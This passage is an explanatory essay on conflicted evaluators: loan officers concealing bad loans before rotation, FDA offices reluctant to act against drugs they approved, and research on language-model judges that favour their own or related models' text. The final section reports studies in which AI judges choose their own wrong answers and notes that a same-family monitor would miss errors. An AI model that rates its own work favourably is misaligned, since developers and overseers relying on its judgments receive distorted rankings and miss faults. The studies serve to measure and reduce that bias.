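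In DeAngelo's terms, the evidence therefore most strongly suggests a change in whether officers reported what they had noticed, though how much they noticed may also have changed. Either way, the officers were capable of accurate ratings. Escalation of commitment is a less natural explanation, because an officer who sincerely believed in her borrower would have no obvious reason to change her mind as a date approached. Still, the prospect of a check may have made some officers reconsider.

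Bad news at the Argentine bank also tended to come before a change of officer, whereas American audit partners' old errors came to light more often after a new partner had arrived. The bank's officers made about ten times as many downgrades in the six months before the likely rotation date as in the six months after it, so most downgrades came from the officer who had something to lose by making them.

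### What a downgrade did to a career

Hertzberg and colleagues explain this behaviour with a simple model of reputation. An able officer's borrower is in good condition with probability *p*, and when a borrower is in trouble, an able officer detects it with probability *q*. For a less able officer, the probabilities are 1 − *p* and 1 − *q*. Because *p* and *q* are both above one half, having a troubled borrower hurts an officer's reputation, while detecting the trouble helps it. If *p* is larger than *q*, the harm to her reputation is greater than the benefit, so she has a reason to keep quiet.

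A new officer did not make the old loans, so she can take credit for finding a problem with one without being blamed for it. The officer she replaces knows that if she stays silent and her successor finds the problem, she will look bad at both lending and detecting trouble. But while the handover is still far off, she can wait to see whether the firm recovers. Recovery was a reasonable hope at the Argentine bank, where 56% of firms rated 2 did not default within two years.

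The researchers had no data on individual pay, so they measured an officer's standing by how many firms the bank let her manage. A downgrade in the six months before the likely rotation date reduced that number by about 15%, and a downgrade seven to twelve months before that date reduced it by about 8%. Officers who downgraded a firm soon after the rotation date, when many had just taken over the firm, suffered no detectable loss.

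Bad news from a successor hurt the previous officer much more. The paper's introduction puts the damage at two to four times that of reporting the news herself, but a later section puts it at four to five times. The difference seems to come from the controls. Without them, a downgrade of her own cost an officer about 10% of her firms and exposure by a successor about 47%, a ratio of 4.5. With controls for the number of rotations she had been through and the riskiness of her firms, the figures were about 15% and 33%, a ratio of 2.3. (The estimates are in logarithms, so the larger percentages are somewhat too high.)

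An officer's career did not suffer when a successor upgraded a firm the officer had rated. A rating that is too pessimistic is also inaccurate, so the bank was not simply punishing inaccuracy.

Neither effect on the officer is known precisely. Exposure by a successor was rare, so its estimated effect rests on few cases. Part of the effect of an officer's own downgrade may also have nothing to do with her reputation. A downgraded firm is more likely to default, and the bank often gave firms in default to a specialist, which would shorten the officer's list of firms even if nobody thought less of her. This is less of a problem for the effect of exposure, because the officer had normally handed over the firm already.

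### The officer's choice as a calculation

These estimates allow a rough comparison of what an officer loses by reporting a problem and what she can expect to lose by hiding it. The expected cost of silence is

chance of a handover × chance that the successor finds the problem × cost of exposure.

In the model, a successor is assumed to be equally likely to be able or less able, so her chance of detecting the problem is the average of *q* and 1 − *q*, which is one half. The chance of a handover comes instead from the bank's records. A monthly chance of 5% is about 14% over three months, compared with 58% when rotation is due.

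| | Successor unlikely | Successor likely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a handover within three months | 14% | 58% |
| Chance that a successor exposes the problem | 7% | 29% |
| Expected cost of silence, with controls (reporting costs 15%) | 2% | 10% |
| Expected cost of silence, without controls (reporting costs 10%) | 3% | 14% |

When a successor is unlikely, an officer who hides the problem can expect to lose 2% or 3% of her firms, depending on the set of estimates, while one who reports it loses 10% or 15%. The prospect of rotation makes the expected loss from hiding the problem about four times as large.

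With a 29% chance of exposure, reporting is the better choice for an officer only if exposure would harm their career more than about 3.4 times as much as reporting would. One of the estimated ratios, 2.3, is below this threshold, and the other, 4.5, is above it. At the lower ratio, reporting would be the better choice only if successors found about three problems in four. The calculation leaves out later handovers and the chance that the firm defaults while the officer still manages it, both of which make silence worse for the officer. The career estimates therefore explain why officers became more honest as rotation approached, but they do not show that honesty was the better choice for every officer.

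Rotation changes only the chance of a handover, but a bank could also change the penalties officers face. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest penalizing officers more heavily when their successors expose them. They also suggest rotating officers at random, since the threat of a successor is what makes them report and the bank would not have to move everyone. By the same calculation, a gentler option could be to take fewer firms away from officers who report their own bad news. On the estimates with controls, if such an officer lost less than 10% of her firms, she could already expect to lose fewer by reporting than by staying silent when rotation was due. But the bank may have good reason to give fewer firms to someone who lends badly.

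If officers hide bad news to protect their careers, those with established reputations should have less reason to do so. Officers in the oldest quarter, who were over 38 in 2000, did not change their ratings systematically as rotation approached, and bad news had no significant effect on their careers. But in Jeffrey's experiment, experienced auditors also escalated their commitment less than inexperienced ones, so either cause could explain the age difference. Officers who had expanded their lending to a firm the most were more optimistically biased, which both explanations also predict. The effect of the rotation date is better evidence for career concerns than either comparison.

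### When a successor cannot check

The threat of a successor works only if the successor can show what the previous officer got wrong. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied a partly state-owned bank in India where this was much harder. This bank also moved its loan officers after about three years. The data cover more than 43,000 crop loans between 2005 and 2012 from 14 rural branches, each with a single loan officer.

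The farmers kept few records, filed no tax returns and had no other accounts with the bank, so an officer had to judge whether a farmer was honest, had relatives who could help in a bad year or was about to give up farming. Farmers repaid each one-year loan in full at the end, so a new officer could not spot trouble early from missed monthly payments. If a loan went bad after the officer who made it had left, the bank could not tell whether she had chosen the borrower carelessly or her successor had neglected him.

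Officers seem to have responded by taking less care. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10 percentage points more likely to default than her earlier loans. The difference was 18 points for the last three months and 22 for the last month. Farmers defaulted on 63% of all loans, meaning they missed the due date, but only 27% of all loans stayed unpaid long enough for the bank to class them as non-performing.

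Loans that actually passed from one officer to another did even worse, with default rates 42 to 48 percentage points higher than those of other loans, depending on the controls. Because farms have good and bad seasons, Bhowal and colleagues also compared loans made just before a handover with loans the new officer made just after it. The earlier loans were 35 to 43 percentage points more likely to default.

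Higher defaults after a handover could mean that rotation is working. A bank officer can hide a failing loan by giving the borrower a new one to pay off the old, a practice called evergreening. If a new officer refuses to continue it, the hidden failures show up as defaults. In that case the Indian result would resemble the extra restatements after a change of audit partner.

Bhowal and colleagues tested this with loans that were due to pass to a new officer but stayed with the officer who made them because her transfer was late. She was still there when the loans fell due, so no newcomer could have exposed anything. They still defaulted about 15 percentage points more often than loans she had expected to manage until they fell due. The effect also appeared among farmers to whom the outgoing officer had lent only once, so she had no earlier loan to conceal. Both results support carelessness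 over evergreening as the explanation.

The new officers may have been careless too. Among loans that changed hands, default rose with the time a loan spent under the new officer. Bhowal and colleagues treat this as suggestive only, because they cannot separate poor selection by the original officer from poor supervision by the new one. Borrowers were also worse off, as a farmer whose loan had changed hands waited more than a month longer for his next one, even if he had repaid.

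Outgoing officers were less likely to lend to farmers who had defaulted before, which was the one thing a successor could check, because the bank kept a record of past defaults. The researchers interpret their results as showing that the same officers took less care where mistakes would leave no evidence. This fits the Argentine result well, because both groups behaved better when someone else could prove they had behaved badly.

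However, Hertzberg and colleagues examined the accuracy of reports, while Bhowal and colleagues examined the quality of loans, so the Indian study does not show that rotation made officers less truthful. The Argentine study cannot show how officers would have behaved without a rotation rule, or whether three years was the best interval. The rule also left a long period in the middle of each relationship when the ratings were of little use. Hertzberg and colleagues think the bank tolerated this because more frequent rotation would have lost too much knowledge of the borrowers.

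A bank can also have someone else check the ratings while the officer keeps the borrower. The Federal Reserve's *interagency guidance on credit risk review systems* describes reviews by staff who are independent of the loans they assess. These reviewers do not have to wait three years, but in the Indian branches they would have had as little information as a successor. Taking the reporting job away from the officer altogether is also difficult because, as Hertzberg and colleagues point out, a borrower may be unwilling to cooperate with someone whose only role is to find bad news.

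## Drug regulators who police the drugs they approved

In the early 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had an Office of Drug Safety whose main job was to look for harm from medicines already on the market. But the power to act on that harm belonged to the Office of New Drugs, which had approved the medicines. Critics attacked this arrangement after September 2004, when the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because a trial had shown that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

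### Who could warn and who could decide

The fullest account of how the two offices worked is *Drug Safety* (2006), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The FDA approves a drug when it judges that the known benefits outweigh the known risks. Trials before approval are often too small or short to reveal rare or slow-developing harm, so more evidence emerges afterwards. The safety office analysed reports of side effects and studies of large groups of patients, and sent its conclusions to the Office of New Drugs. That office decided whether to seek a stronger warning, restrict distribution or propose taking the drug off the market.

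The Office of New Drugs, which approves drugs, also had far more staff than the safety office, 715 to 106 in 2005. The safety office and its predecessors had eight directors in ten years. Its main surveillance division completed about 600 safety analyses in 2004. The Office of New Drugs had requested 71% of them, and the division started only 7% on its own initiative.

An FDA safety scientist could therefore report a problem to colleagues, and the public might still not hear about it. The warning that mattered for patients was the FDA's public one, and the office that decided whether to issue it had already endorsed the drug.

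### The Vioxx hearing

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. A Merck trial of about 8,000 patients compared it with naproxen, an older painkiller, and found that patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks at five times the rate. Merck gave the FDA the results in June 2000, but the label did not change until April 2002. Merck said naproxen had protected patients' hearts. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out by itself. The epidemiologist Bruce Psaty later told senators, however, that the difference was far too large for naproxen to explain.

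David Graham, a scientist in the safety office, studied Vioxx's heart risks with the health plan Kaiser Permanente. Compared with patients on a similar drug, Celebrex, those on high-dose Vioxx had 3.7 times the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death, and those on low doses had 1.5 times the risk. In his November 2004 testimony, published in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004), he estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 139,000 additional heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States.

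Graham blamed the FDA's structure, in which the group that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it. He called this "an inherent conflict of interest". He said that a reviewing division regards a drug as "its own child" and almost always responds to a serious safety problem with denial. He had wanted to conclude that nobody should take high-dose Vioxx. According to Graham, the head of the Office of New Drugs suggested that he change this conclusion because the FDA was not considering a warning against the high dose.

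Graham's account of denial resembles escalation of commitment. Curt Furberg, an epidemiologist on an FDA advisory committee, emphasized reputation more. He said in *Bitter Pill*, a March 2005 article in *Government Executive*, that when a safety problem appears, the people who approved the drug "take that as criticism".

But Graham also described resistance from people who had not approved Vioxx. He called the managers of his own office the second greatest obstacle, and said that one of them had dismissed his study as "a scientific rumor". He thought they wanted to please the Office of New Drugs. If so, they kept silent out of deference to a powerful office, and they might have done that even if it had no past decision to defend. They may also have doubted the study. GAO reports that in 2001 safety office staff had concluded that the side-effect reports were too weak to show that Vioxx caused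 heart problems, because many of the patients were elderly and already at risk.

Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the Office of New Drugs, answered for the FDA at the hearing. She said the FDA had partly funded Graham's study, that specialists had questioned its design and statistics, and that he had revised his conclusions voluntarily. The label already advised against long-term use of the high dose. Other studies of patient records had reached conflicting conclusions about the risk, and she argued that long trials against placebo were most likely to settle the question. She said the trial that led Merck to withdraw the drug was the first to show a difference from placebo.

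Her answer gives a plausible reason for waiting that is unrelated to protecting an earlier decision. But she was a senior member of the office Graham was accusing, and Graham was defending his own study. The testimony shows that the two sides disagreed about the evidence, but not how the same officials would have judged it if someone else had approved Vioxx.

### The dispute over Arava

Graham told the senators that he had recommended withdrawing 12 drugs during his career and that only two were still on sale. One was Arava, a rheumatoid arthritis treatment. GAO compiled histories of four drugs, and its account of the argument about Arava is the most detailed.

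The FDA approved Arava in September 1998, knowing that it could affect the liver. In March 2001 a safety evaluator found 11 reports of liver failure and fatal hepatitis, and recommended that the label mention deaths. The Office of New Drugs refused. Its officials doubted that Arava had caused the damage and thought the existing label was adequate.

A year later the campaign group Public Citizen petitioned the FDA to ban the drug, and the Office of New Drugs asked the safety office for a fuller review. The safety staff concluded that the risks greatly exceeded the benefits and recommended withdrawal. Their division director agreed, but the head of the safety office and his superior did not. A panel of senior staff, including managers from both offices, examined 16 American cases of liver failure and judged that Arava had probably caused only two. Outside consultants, including two liver specialists,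 found some possible cases but no definite ones. A safety evaluator who had not worked on the first review then examined 13 foreign cases and found a possible link.

In March 2003 the FDA took the question to an advisory committee of outside experts. The Office of New Drugs presented its own analysis. It thought the safety staff's analysis had no scientific merit and did not let them present it. The committee voted unanimously that Arava's benefits outweighed its risks. The leaders of the FDA's drug centre, which contained both offices, later sent a memo accusing the safety reviewers of a "bias toward concluding that the risk is as large as possible".

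The approving office's position on withdrawal had considerable support from people with no approval to defend. The committee's vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because the members did not hear the opposing analysis from the people who had made it. The liver specialists' support is stronger evidence, though the Office of New Drugs had hired them. The FDA also told GAO that about 20 people from both offices had discussed the cases at two meetings, and that everyone had a full opportunity to speak.

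The earlier dispute over the label looks worse for the approving office. In June 2003 the FDA added a statement that rare cases of severe liver injury, some fatal, had occurred in patients taking Arava. The safety evaluator had requested something close to this 27 months earlier. The Office of New Drugs said the accumulated evidence now justified the change. That may be true, but a warning that deaths have been reported requires much less proof than a ban.

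In February 2004, the Office of New Drugs kept another safety analysis from an advisory committee. Andrew Mosholder, of the safety office, had linked antidepressants to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children. The Office of New Drugs considered his work preliminary because drug companies might have classified suicidal events inconsistently, and it asked outside experts to reclassify the events. Their work confirmed his conclusion, and that October the FDA asked for a boxed warning, the most serious kind a prescription drug can carry. According to Government Executive, British regulators had used the same data in December 2003 to warn against giving most of these drugs to minors. The directors of the drug centre and the Office of New Drugs later told GAO that restricting Mosholder's presentation had been a mistake.

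### When the approving office agreed

If approval made the office blind to harm, we would expect it to resist regularly. The four histories are more mixed than that.

| Drug and use | Harm | Positions of the two offices | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arava, arthritis | Liver failure | Disagreed about the cause and about withdrawal | Stronger warning in 2003, still on sale in 2006 |
| Baycol, cholesterol | Muscle breakdown | Agreed from the start | Withdrawn in August 2001 |
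| Bextra, pain | Severe skin reactions | Disagreed about a boxed warning for five months | Boxed warning in December 2004, withdrawn in April 2005 |
| Propulsid, heartburn | Dangerous heart rhythms | Agreed about the danger, with staff divided over the remedy | Withdrawn in 2000 |

Baycol is the clearest counterexample. The FDA approved a new high dose in July 2000. Nine months later, in April 2001, a safety evaluator warned about deaths. The medical officer responsible for the drug agreed that the reports were alarming and asked for more analysis. The manufacturer withdrew every dose within four months.

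With Propulsid, a call for withdrawal came from within the Office of New Drugs. The medical officer responsible for the drug there concluded in 1997 that it should come off the market, but the FDA continued to negotiate label changes. GAO cites a study that found the 1998 warning had not significantly reduced prescriptions for patients who should not have received the drug.

Bextra's history gives some evidence both for and against the view that regulators protect drugs they have approved. In March 2004 safety staff recommended a boxed warning because reported skin reactions were 8 to 13 times as common as with similar drugs. The Office of New Drugs asked for two more comparisons before it agreed in August. The safety staff thought one of these, with an antibiotic, was inappropriate. In February 2005 outside advisers voted 17 to 13 to keep Bextra on sale, but the FDA later asked the manufacturer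 to withdraw it. The head of the Office of New Drugs helped write the memo explaining why.

GAO chose drugs with significant safety problems that the FDA had acted on, so its case histories cannot include a warning that the approving office successfully suppressed. GAO also cautions against generalising from them. The safety office kept no record of which actions its staff had recommended or what happened next, and could not summarise its recommendations for 2004, so nobody could calculate how often the approving office rejected its advice.

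A rejection rate alone would not be enough, because the FDA had approved every drug in question, so there was no unendorsed group for comparison. Researchers could have compared drugs whose original reviewers had left with drugs whose reviewers were still in charge, much as others did with auditors and loan officers, but these histories don't include that comparison.

### Other reasons for delay

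Some of the delay came after the approving office had changed its mind. It asked for a boxed warning on Bextra in August 2004, and the FDA announced the warning in December. The FDA could propose withdrawing a drug's approval but had no explicit power to order a label change, so it had to negotiate with the manufacturer. A completely independent safety office would have faced the same obstacle. The 22 months before the Vioxx label changed also included negotiations with Merck, and the record does not show how much of that time was due to reluctance inside the FDA.

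Weak data would also have slowed any regulator. Doctors and patients report only some side effects, so regulators cannot tell from the reports how often a drug causes harm. The reports are most useful for events that are otherwise rare, such as liver failure, and much less useful for common events such as heart attacks. The FDA could seldom require a new study after approval, and companies completed only about a quarter of the studies they had agreed to do. The safety office had less than $1 million a year for outside research, while a single long-term safety trial could cost $3 million to $7 million.

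Workload is also a plausible cause, though the evidence for it is less direct. The law that allowed the FDA to collect fees from drug companies also set deadlines for reviewing new drugs, and the approving office had to meet them while dealing with problems in drugs it had already approved. Critics also worried that the fees might make officials reluctant to confront the companies that paid them. In a 2002 government survey of drug centre staff, 18% said they had felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend approval, despite safety concerns. That pressure came before approval, so a wish to defend an earlier approval is unlikely to explain it.

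The two offices also had different standards of proof. Safety staff worked mainly with side-effect reports and patient records, while the approving office preferred randomised trials. Graham complained that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not. A threshold that high will miss real harm even if the reviewer has had no previous involvement with the drug. GAO found that the FDA had no established criteria for what action to take and when, so decisions depended on individual judgment. Clear criteria might have shortened some disputes, and would have made it easier to tell when an office was applying a stricter test to evidence against drugs it had approved.

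### Whether to separate the two jobs

In testimony about Vioxx, Psaty and Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford rheumatologist, told the Senate Finance Committee that the FDA needed an independent safety office. Psaty wanted this office to decide on label changes and withdrawals in consultation with disinterested outsiders. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness* (2007) describes a more drastic proposal to move drug safety to another agency. Its supporters pointed to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and is independent of the aviation regulator. The comparison is imperfect because that board can only recommend changes, which the Office of Drug Safety could already do.

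The argument for letting the office that approves drugs also monitor their safety is that it knows their benefits as well as their risks. A risk of liver failure may be acceptable in a drug for a crippling disease with few other treatments, but not in one for mild headaches. The head of the Office of New Drugs told GAO that his medical staff could weigh a drug's safety against its effectiveness, the disease and the alternatives. An office responsible only for safety might be blamed for every harm it missed but get little blame for driving useful drugs off the market. Robert Temple, the drug centre's director of medical policy, told Government Executive that it does no good to tell the world falsely that a useful drug is harmful.

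This is a good reason to consult the approving office, but a weaker reason to let it make the final decision. Its staff could explain a drug's benefits to someone else, who would then weigh them against the harm. The office could still influence the outcome by choosing what to present, as the Arava hearing suggests, so the safety staff would also need a guaranteed right to speak.

### What changed

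In 2005 the FDA created a Drug Safety Oversight Board, made up mostly of its own officials, with equal numbers from the two offices. Members who had worked on a drug's approval or safety review could not vote on that drug, a rule that dealt directly with prior endorsement by individuals. But the board could only advise the director of the drug centre, who was responsible for both offices. A separate procedure for staff who disagreed with a decision also depended on the director, who helped decide whether to open a case and then made the final ruling. By February 2006 nobody had used either the board or this procedure to settle a formal dispute.

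GAO recommended that the FDA track safety recommendations and their outcomes, finish a long-delayed policy on major safety decisions, make its dispute procedure more independent, and clarify when safety staff could address advisory committees. It also suggested that Congress consider expanding the FDA's power to require studies. It did not recommend taking the final decision away from the Office of New Drugs. The FDA called the conclusions reasonable but objected to GAO's description of the safety office as a consultant, saying the two offices were equal partners. GAO kept the description because only the Office of New Drugs could make the final decision.

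The FDA later renamed the safety office and had its head report directly to the drug centre's director, as the head of the Office of New Drugs already did. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, reviewed the system in 2006 at the FDA's request. According to the Congressional Research Service, its committee discussed separating the offices but did not recommend it, and proposed other changes to the FDA's organisation and culture.

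The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of September 2007 gave the FDA the power to require safety studies and label changes after approval, but kept the office that approves drugs and the office that monitors their safety in the same drug centre. If limited legal powers had caused most of the delay, warnings should have reached labels faster after 2007, even where the approving office still made the decision.

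## Language-model judges that prefer their own text

The record on Vioxx and Arava cannot show how the same officials would have judged a drug that someone else had approved. Researchers can get much closer to that comparison with language models, by having one model judge thousands of texts, some of which it wrote. Developers use language-model judges to rank competing models and, during training, to choose the answers a model learns to imitate. A judge that prefers its own text could therefore distort the rankings and pass its habits on to other models.

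In most of this research, the judge has written some of the text it evaluates but has not previously endorsed it, and it usually isn't told which text is its own. It has no reputation at stake and sees no earlier decision, so the main candidate causes of its preference are familiarity, repeated mistakes and real differences in quality.

### Scoring one text or comparing two

A developer can ask a judge to rate a single text, say from 1 to 5, or to choose the better of two. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and researchers can often learn more from these probabilities than from the printed answer alone. If a judge gives "4" a probability of 60% and "5" a probability of 40%, its average rating is 4.4. If it gives the first of two texts a probability of 70%, that figure measures how strongly it favours that text.

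People tend to be more consistent when they compare two texts than when they score a single text, but a model's choice can depend on which text comes first. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%. Researchers therefore usually ask the model twice, once in each order, and average the two results or count a contradiction as a tie.

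### Recognition and preference in news summaries

Panickssery and colleagues wanted to know whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. They took 1,000 articles from each of two news collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also contain human summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 each summarised the articles.

To measure self-preference, the researchers showed a model its own summary next to one from another model or a person and asked which was better. To measure self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own output from that of others, they showed it the same kind of pair and asked which summary it had written. Both scores run from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference or no recognition. They also showed the model one summary at a time and asked it either to rate the summary from 1 to 5 or to answer yes or no to whether it had written it.

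In the paired test, all three models recognised their own summaries more often than chance. GPT-4 did best, with an accuracy of 73.5%, while Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from the human ones. When the models were given one summary at a time, only GPT-4 could still identify authors with any real success, and even GPT-4 was strongly biased against labelling any summary as its own, including those it had written.

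All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. The researchers had no human ratings of quality, but they could check for bias by adding the scores of two models that judged the same pairs. Suppose GPT-4 favours its own summaries over GPT-3.5's with a score of 0.7. If both models judged by the same standard, GPT-3.5 should give its own summaries 0.3, for a total of 1. The real totals were above 1, so for some articles both models must have favoured their own summaries. The totals don't show which model was wrong, and two models with different tastes could produce the same result if each writes the way it likes.

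The researchers then changed how well the models recognised their own text by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries on 500 articles and tested them on the other 500. Both were over 90% accurate. Across the fine-tuned models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition, and training on one news collection had a similar effect on results for the other.

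### Does recognition cause the preference?

A correlation between self-recognition and self-preference could arise because a model that writes better summaries finds them easier to identify and rightly prefers them. Panickssery and colleagues tested part of this explanation by comparing summaries from before and after the fine-tuning. They excluded a few runs that produced nonsense. In the remaining runs, judges gave the newer summaries an average preference of 0.46, so the training had not made the summaries better.

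The researchers also fine-tuned models to say which of two summaries was longer, had more vowels or was easier to read, and trained others to always answer "1" or to answer at random. These models fell on the same line, which the researchers take as evidence that fine-tuning alone did not create the link. But some of these controls are weak. A model that always answers "1" will score 0.5 on both measures once the two orders are averaged, whatever causes self-preference.

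A more serious difficulty is that the recognition and preference tests are almost identical in form. In both, a model sees two summaries and answers "1" or "2". A model fine-tuned on hundreds of articles to recognise its own summaries may keep choosing them when the question changes from "which did you write?" to "which is better?". Fine-tuning would then raise both scores without showing that recognition affects how an ordinary judge assesses quality.

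In another experiment, the researchers labelled the source of each summary instead of fine-tuning the models. When they swapped the labels on the XSUM summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as their own. The swap made no clear difference on the CNN/DailyMail summaries or for Llama 2. Telling a model who wrote a summary can therefore influence some of its judgments, but the experiment cannot show that a model identifies the source itself when there is no label.

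Panickssery and colleagues say their experiments support the causal hypothesis but do not fully validate it. They suggest paraphrasing a model's text so that the model no longer recognises it, then measuring the preference again. They also acknowledge that they did not control for the true quality of the summaries.

### Predictable text

A judge might favour its own text without any idea who wrote it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that judges favour text they find predictable, and that a model's own text usually is. They measure predictability by perplexity. If a model gives the words of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, each based on the question and the words before it, then

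perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If each of four words has a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. If the last word has a probability of 1/32 instead, the perplexity rises to 4. A model writes by choosing words it gives a high probability, so its own text tends to have a low perplexity.

A judge could plausibly give higher marks to low-perplexity text, no matter who wrote it, because of how models are trained. Training lowers the perplexity of the text a model learns from, including the examples of good conversation that developers use to shape its answers. Text that still has high perplexity is more likely to be unlike those examples or to concern a subject the model handles badly.

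Wataoka and colleagues first measured self-preference with Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of cases when they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% when they preferred the other model's. The difference, 0.52, is its bias score, the highest of the eight models tested. Three of the smaller models had negative scores, meaning they undervalued their own answers.

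The researchers then grouped pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity. Four of six models favoured the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the more predictable one, more strongly than people did. Four of the six also chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers when the difference in perplexity was the same. If recognising their own text made these models favour it further, they should have chosen it more often.

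However, the researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they could not test the explanation on the judge with the largest bias. They added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which were also more sensitive to perplexity than people, but the collection had no human votes on those models' own answers. The models that completed the test may have been too weak to recognise themselves.

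The two explanations also overlap. Low perplexity could be one way a model recognises its own text, in which case controlling for perplexity would remove part of the effect of recognition. The explanations differ most clearly over text by another author that is very predictable to the judge. The familiarity explanation predicts that the judge will favour such text, while the recognition explanation predicts this only if the judge mistakes the text for its own.

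### When the preference is deserved

A strong model may choose its own answers because they are better. In the invented figures below, three judges each compare their own answers with a rival model's.

| | Own answer is really better | Judge chooses its own answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Judge B | 50% | 65% | +15 points |
| Judge C | 30% | 50% | +20 points |

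Judge A chooses its own answers most often, but no more often than they are better. Judge C looks neutral but chooses its own answers far more often than they are better. Judge A's total could still hide a bias. Suppose its answer is better in 80 of 100 pairs, and it chooses its own answer in 70 of those 80 and in 10 of the 20 where it is worse. It would choose itself 80 times, which matches the number of pairs where its answer is better, even though it favoured half of its inferior answers.

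Human votes are a useful check on quality, but mistakes in them can make an unbiased judge look biased. In the conversations that Wataoka and colleagues used, people preferred GPT-4's answer in about 88% of the pairs it judged. If its answers were better in 950 of 1,000 pairs and people voted for the worse answer 8% of the time, they would vote against GPT-4 in 122 pairs, including 76 where its answer was better. A perfect judge would then agree with only 38% of the votes against GPT-4 and over 99% of the votes for it. That judge's bias score would be 0.62, higher than GPT-4's. GPT-4 may still have been biased, but its score alone is weak evidence of that.

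### Tasks with checkable answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks whose answers a computer can check, so they did not need human votes. They gave models 500 mathematics problems from MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and programming exercises from MBPP+, where a program is correct if it passes a set of tests.

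Eleven models acted as judges, from small to large versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Each judge compared its own answers with those of seven other models, which were the same for every judge. It wasn't told which model wrote which answer, and it could call a tie. Chen and colleagues call self-preference legitimate when the judge's own answer is correct and the other is wrong, and harmful when the judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one.

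Models that did better on a task also tended to judge answers to it better, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tasks. They also chose their own answers more often, and this preference was mostly justified. The results for Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model in the study, illustrate both points.

| Task | Chooses its own answer, all pairs | Own answer correct when chosen, if only one is correct | Chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one |
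|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% |
| General knowledge | 52.5% | 84.1% | 73.5% |
| Programming | 30.7% | 85.1% | 62.7% |

The last two columns are compatible because a model can be right nearly every time it chooses itself and still be poor at rejecting its own mistakes. Suppose a judge's answer is the correct one in 970 of 1,000 pairs, and it chooses that answer in 950 of them. In the other 30 pairs its answer is wrong, but it still chooses it in 26. About 97% of its self-preference is then legitimate, yet it chooses 87% of its own wrong answers. Those 26 bad choices may hardly matter for ranking models, but a monitor that made them would miss 26 of the 30 errors it is meant to catch.

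The 86% figure for mathematics is less reliable than it looks because a few unusual problems have a large influence on it. It is an average over the seven rival models, with equal weight for each. Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answer in 53% of cases against GPT-4o, 50% against Mistral-Small, and 100% against the other five, all weaker models. It can't have lost to those five often, so their 100% rates must come from few problems.

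Chen and colleagues also let judges write out their reasoning before reaching a verdict. On mathematics, this reduced Qwen2.5-7B's preference for its own wrong answers from 57% to 19%. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figure fell from 71% to 56%, and it was 35% for a related model trained to reason at greater length. The improvement was smaller on general knowledge, where Llama 3.1-8B's figure fell from 48% to 41%. The comparison with the reasoning models is less controlled than the comparison between prompts, because those models also produced different answers to judge.

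None of this establishes that authorship causes the harmful choices. If a judge repeats its original misunderstanding of a problem, it would appear to favor its own answer even if it would accept the same mistake from any other author.

### Bias towards related models

Many useful texts have no single correct answer, so *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human scores as an independent measure of quality. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families each answered 596 requests, giving 5,364 answers. Three trained people rated each answer on qualities such as completeness, factual correctness and helpfulness, and the same nine models then rated the answers one at a time.

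The researchers used regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate contribution of several factors to a score. Leaving out an adjustment for the quality being rated, their model says that

judge's score = usual leniency + (sensitivity × human score) + self-bias + family bias + error.

The self-bias applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family bias only when a related model wrote it. In one simulated example, the sensitivity is 0.8 and the self-bias is 0.25. If two answers both had a human score of 0.5, a judge with no general leniency would give 0.40 to the one from an unrelated model and 0.65 to its own. General leniency raises the scores of all models, so it doesn't count as self-bias.

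After this adjustment, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave their own answers higher scores. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores. Claude and GPT judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the scores of both older Claude models.

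The effects were small. Most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues describe a difference of 0.02 as comparable to the self-bias they found. A bias that small can still reverse the ranking of two closely matched models. Family bias also makes it less safe to have one model check another from the same company. This bias fits the familiarity explanation, since related models may share training data and style, but they could also share correct knowledge or mistaken standards that the human raters lacked.

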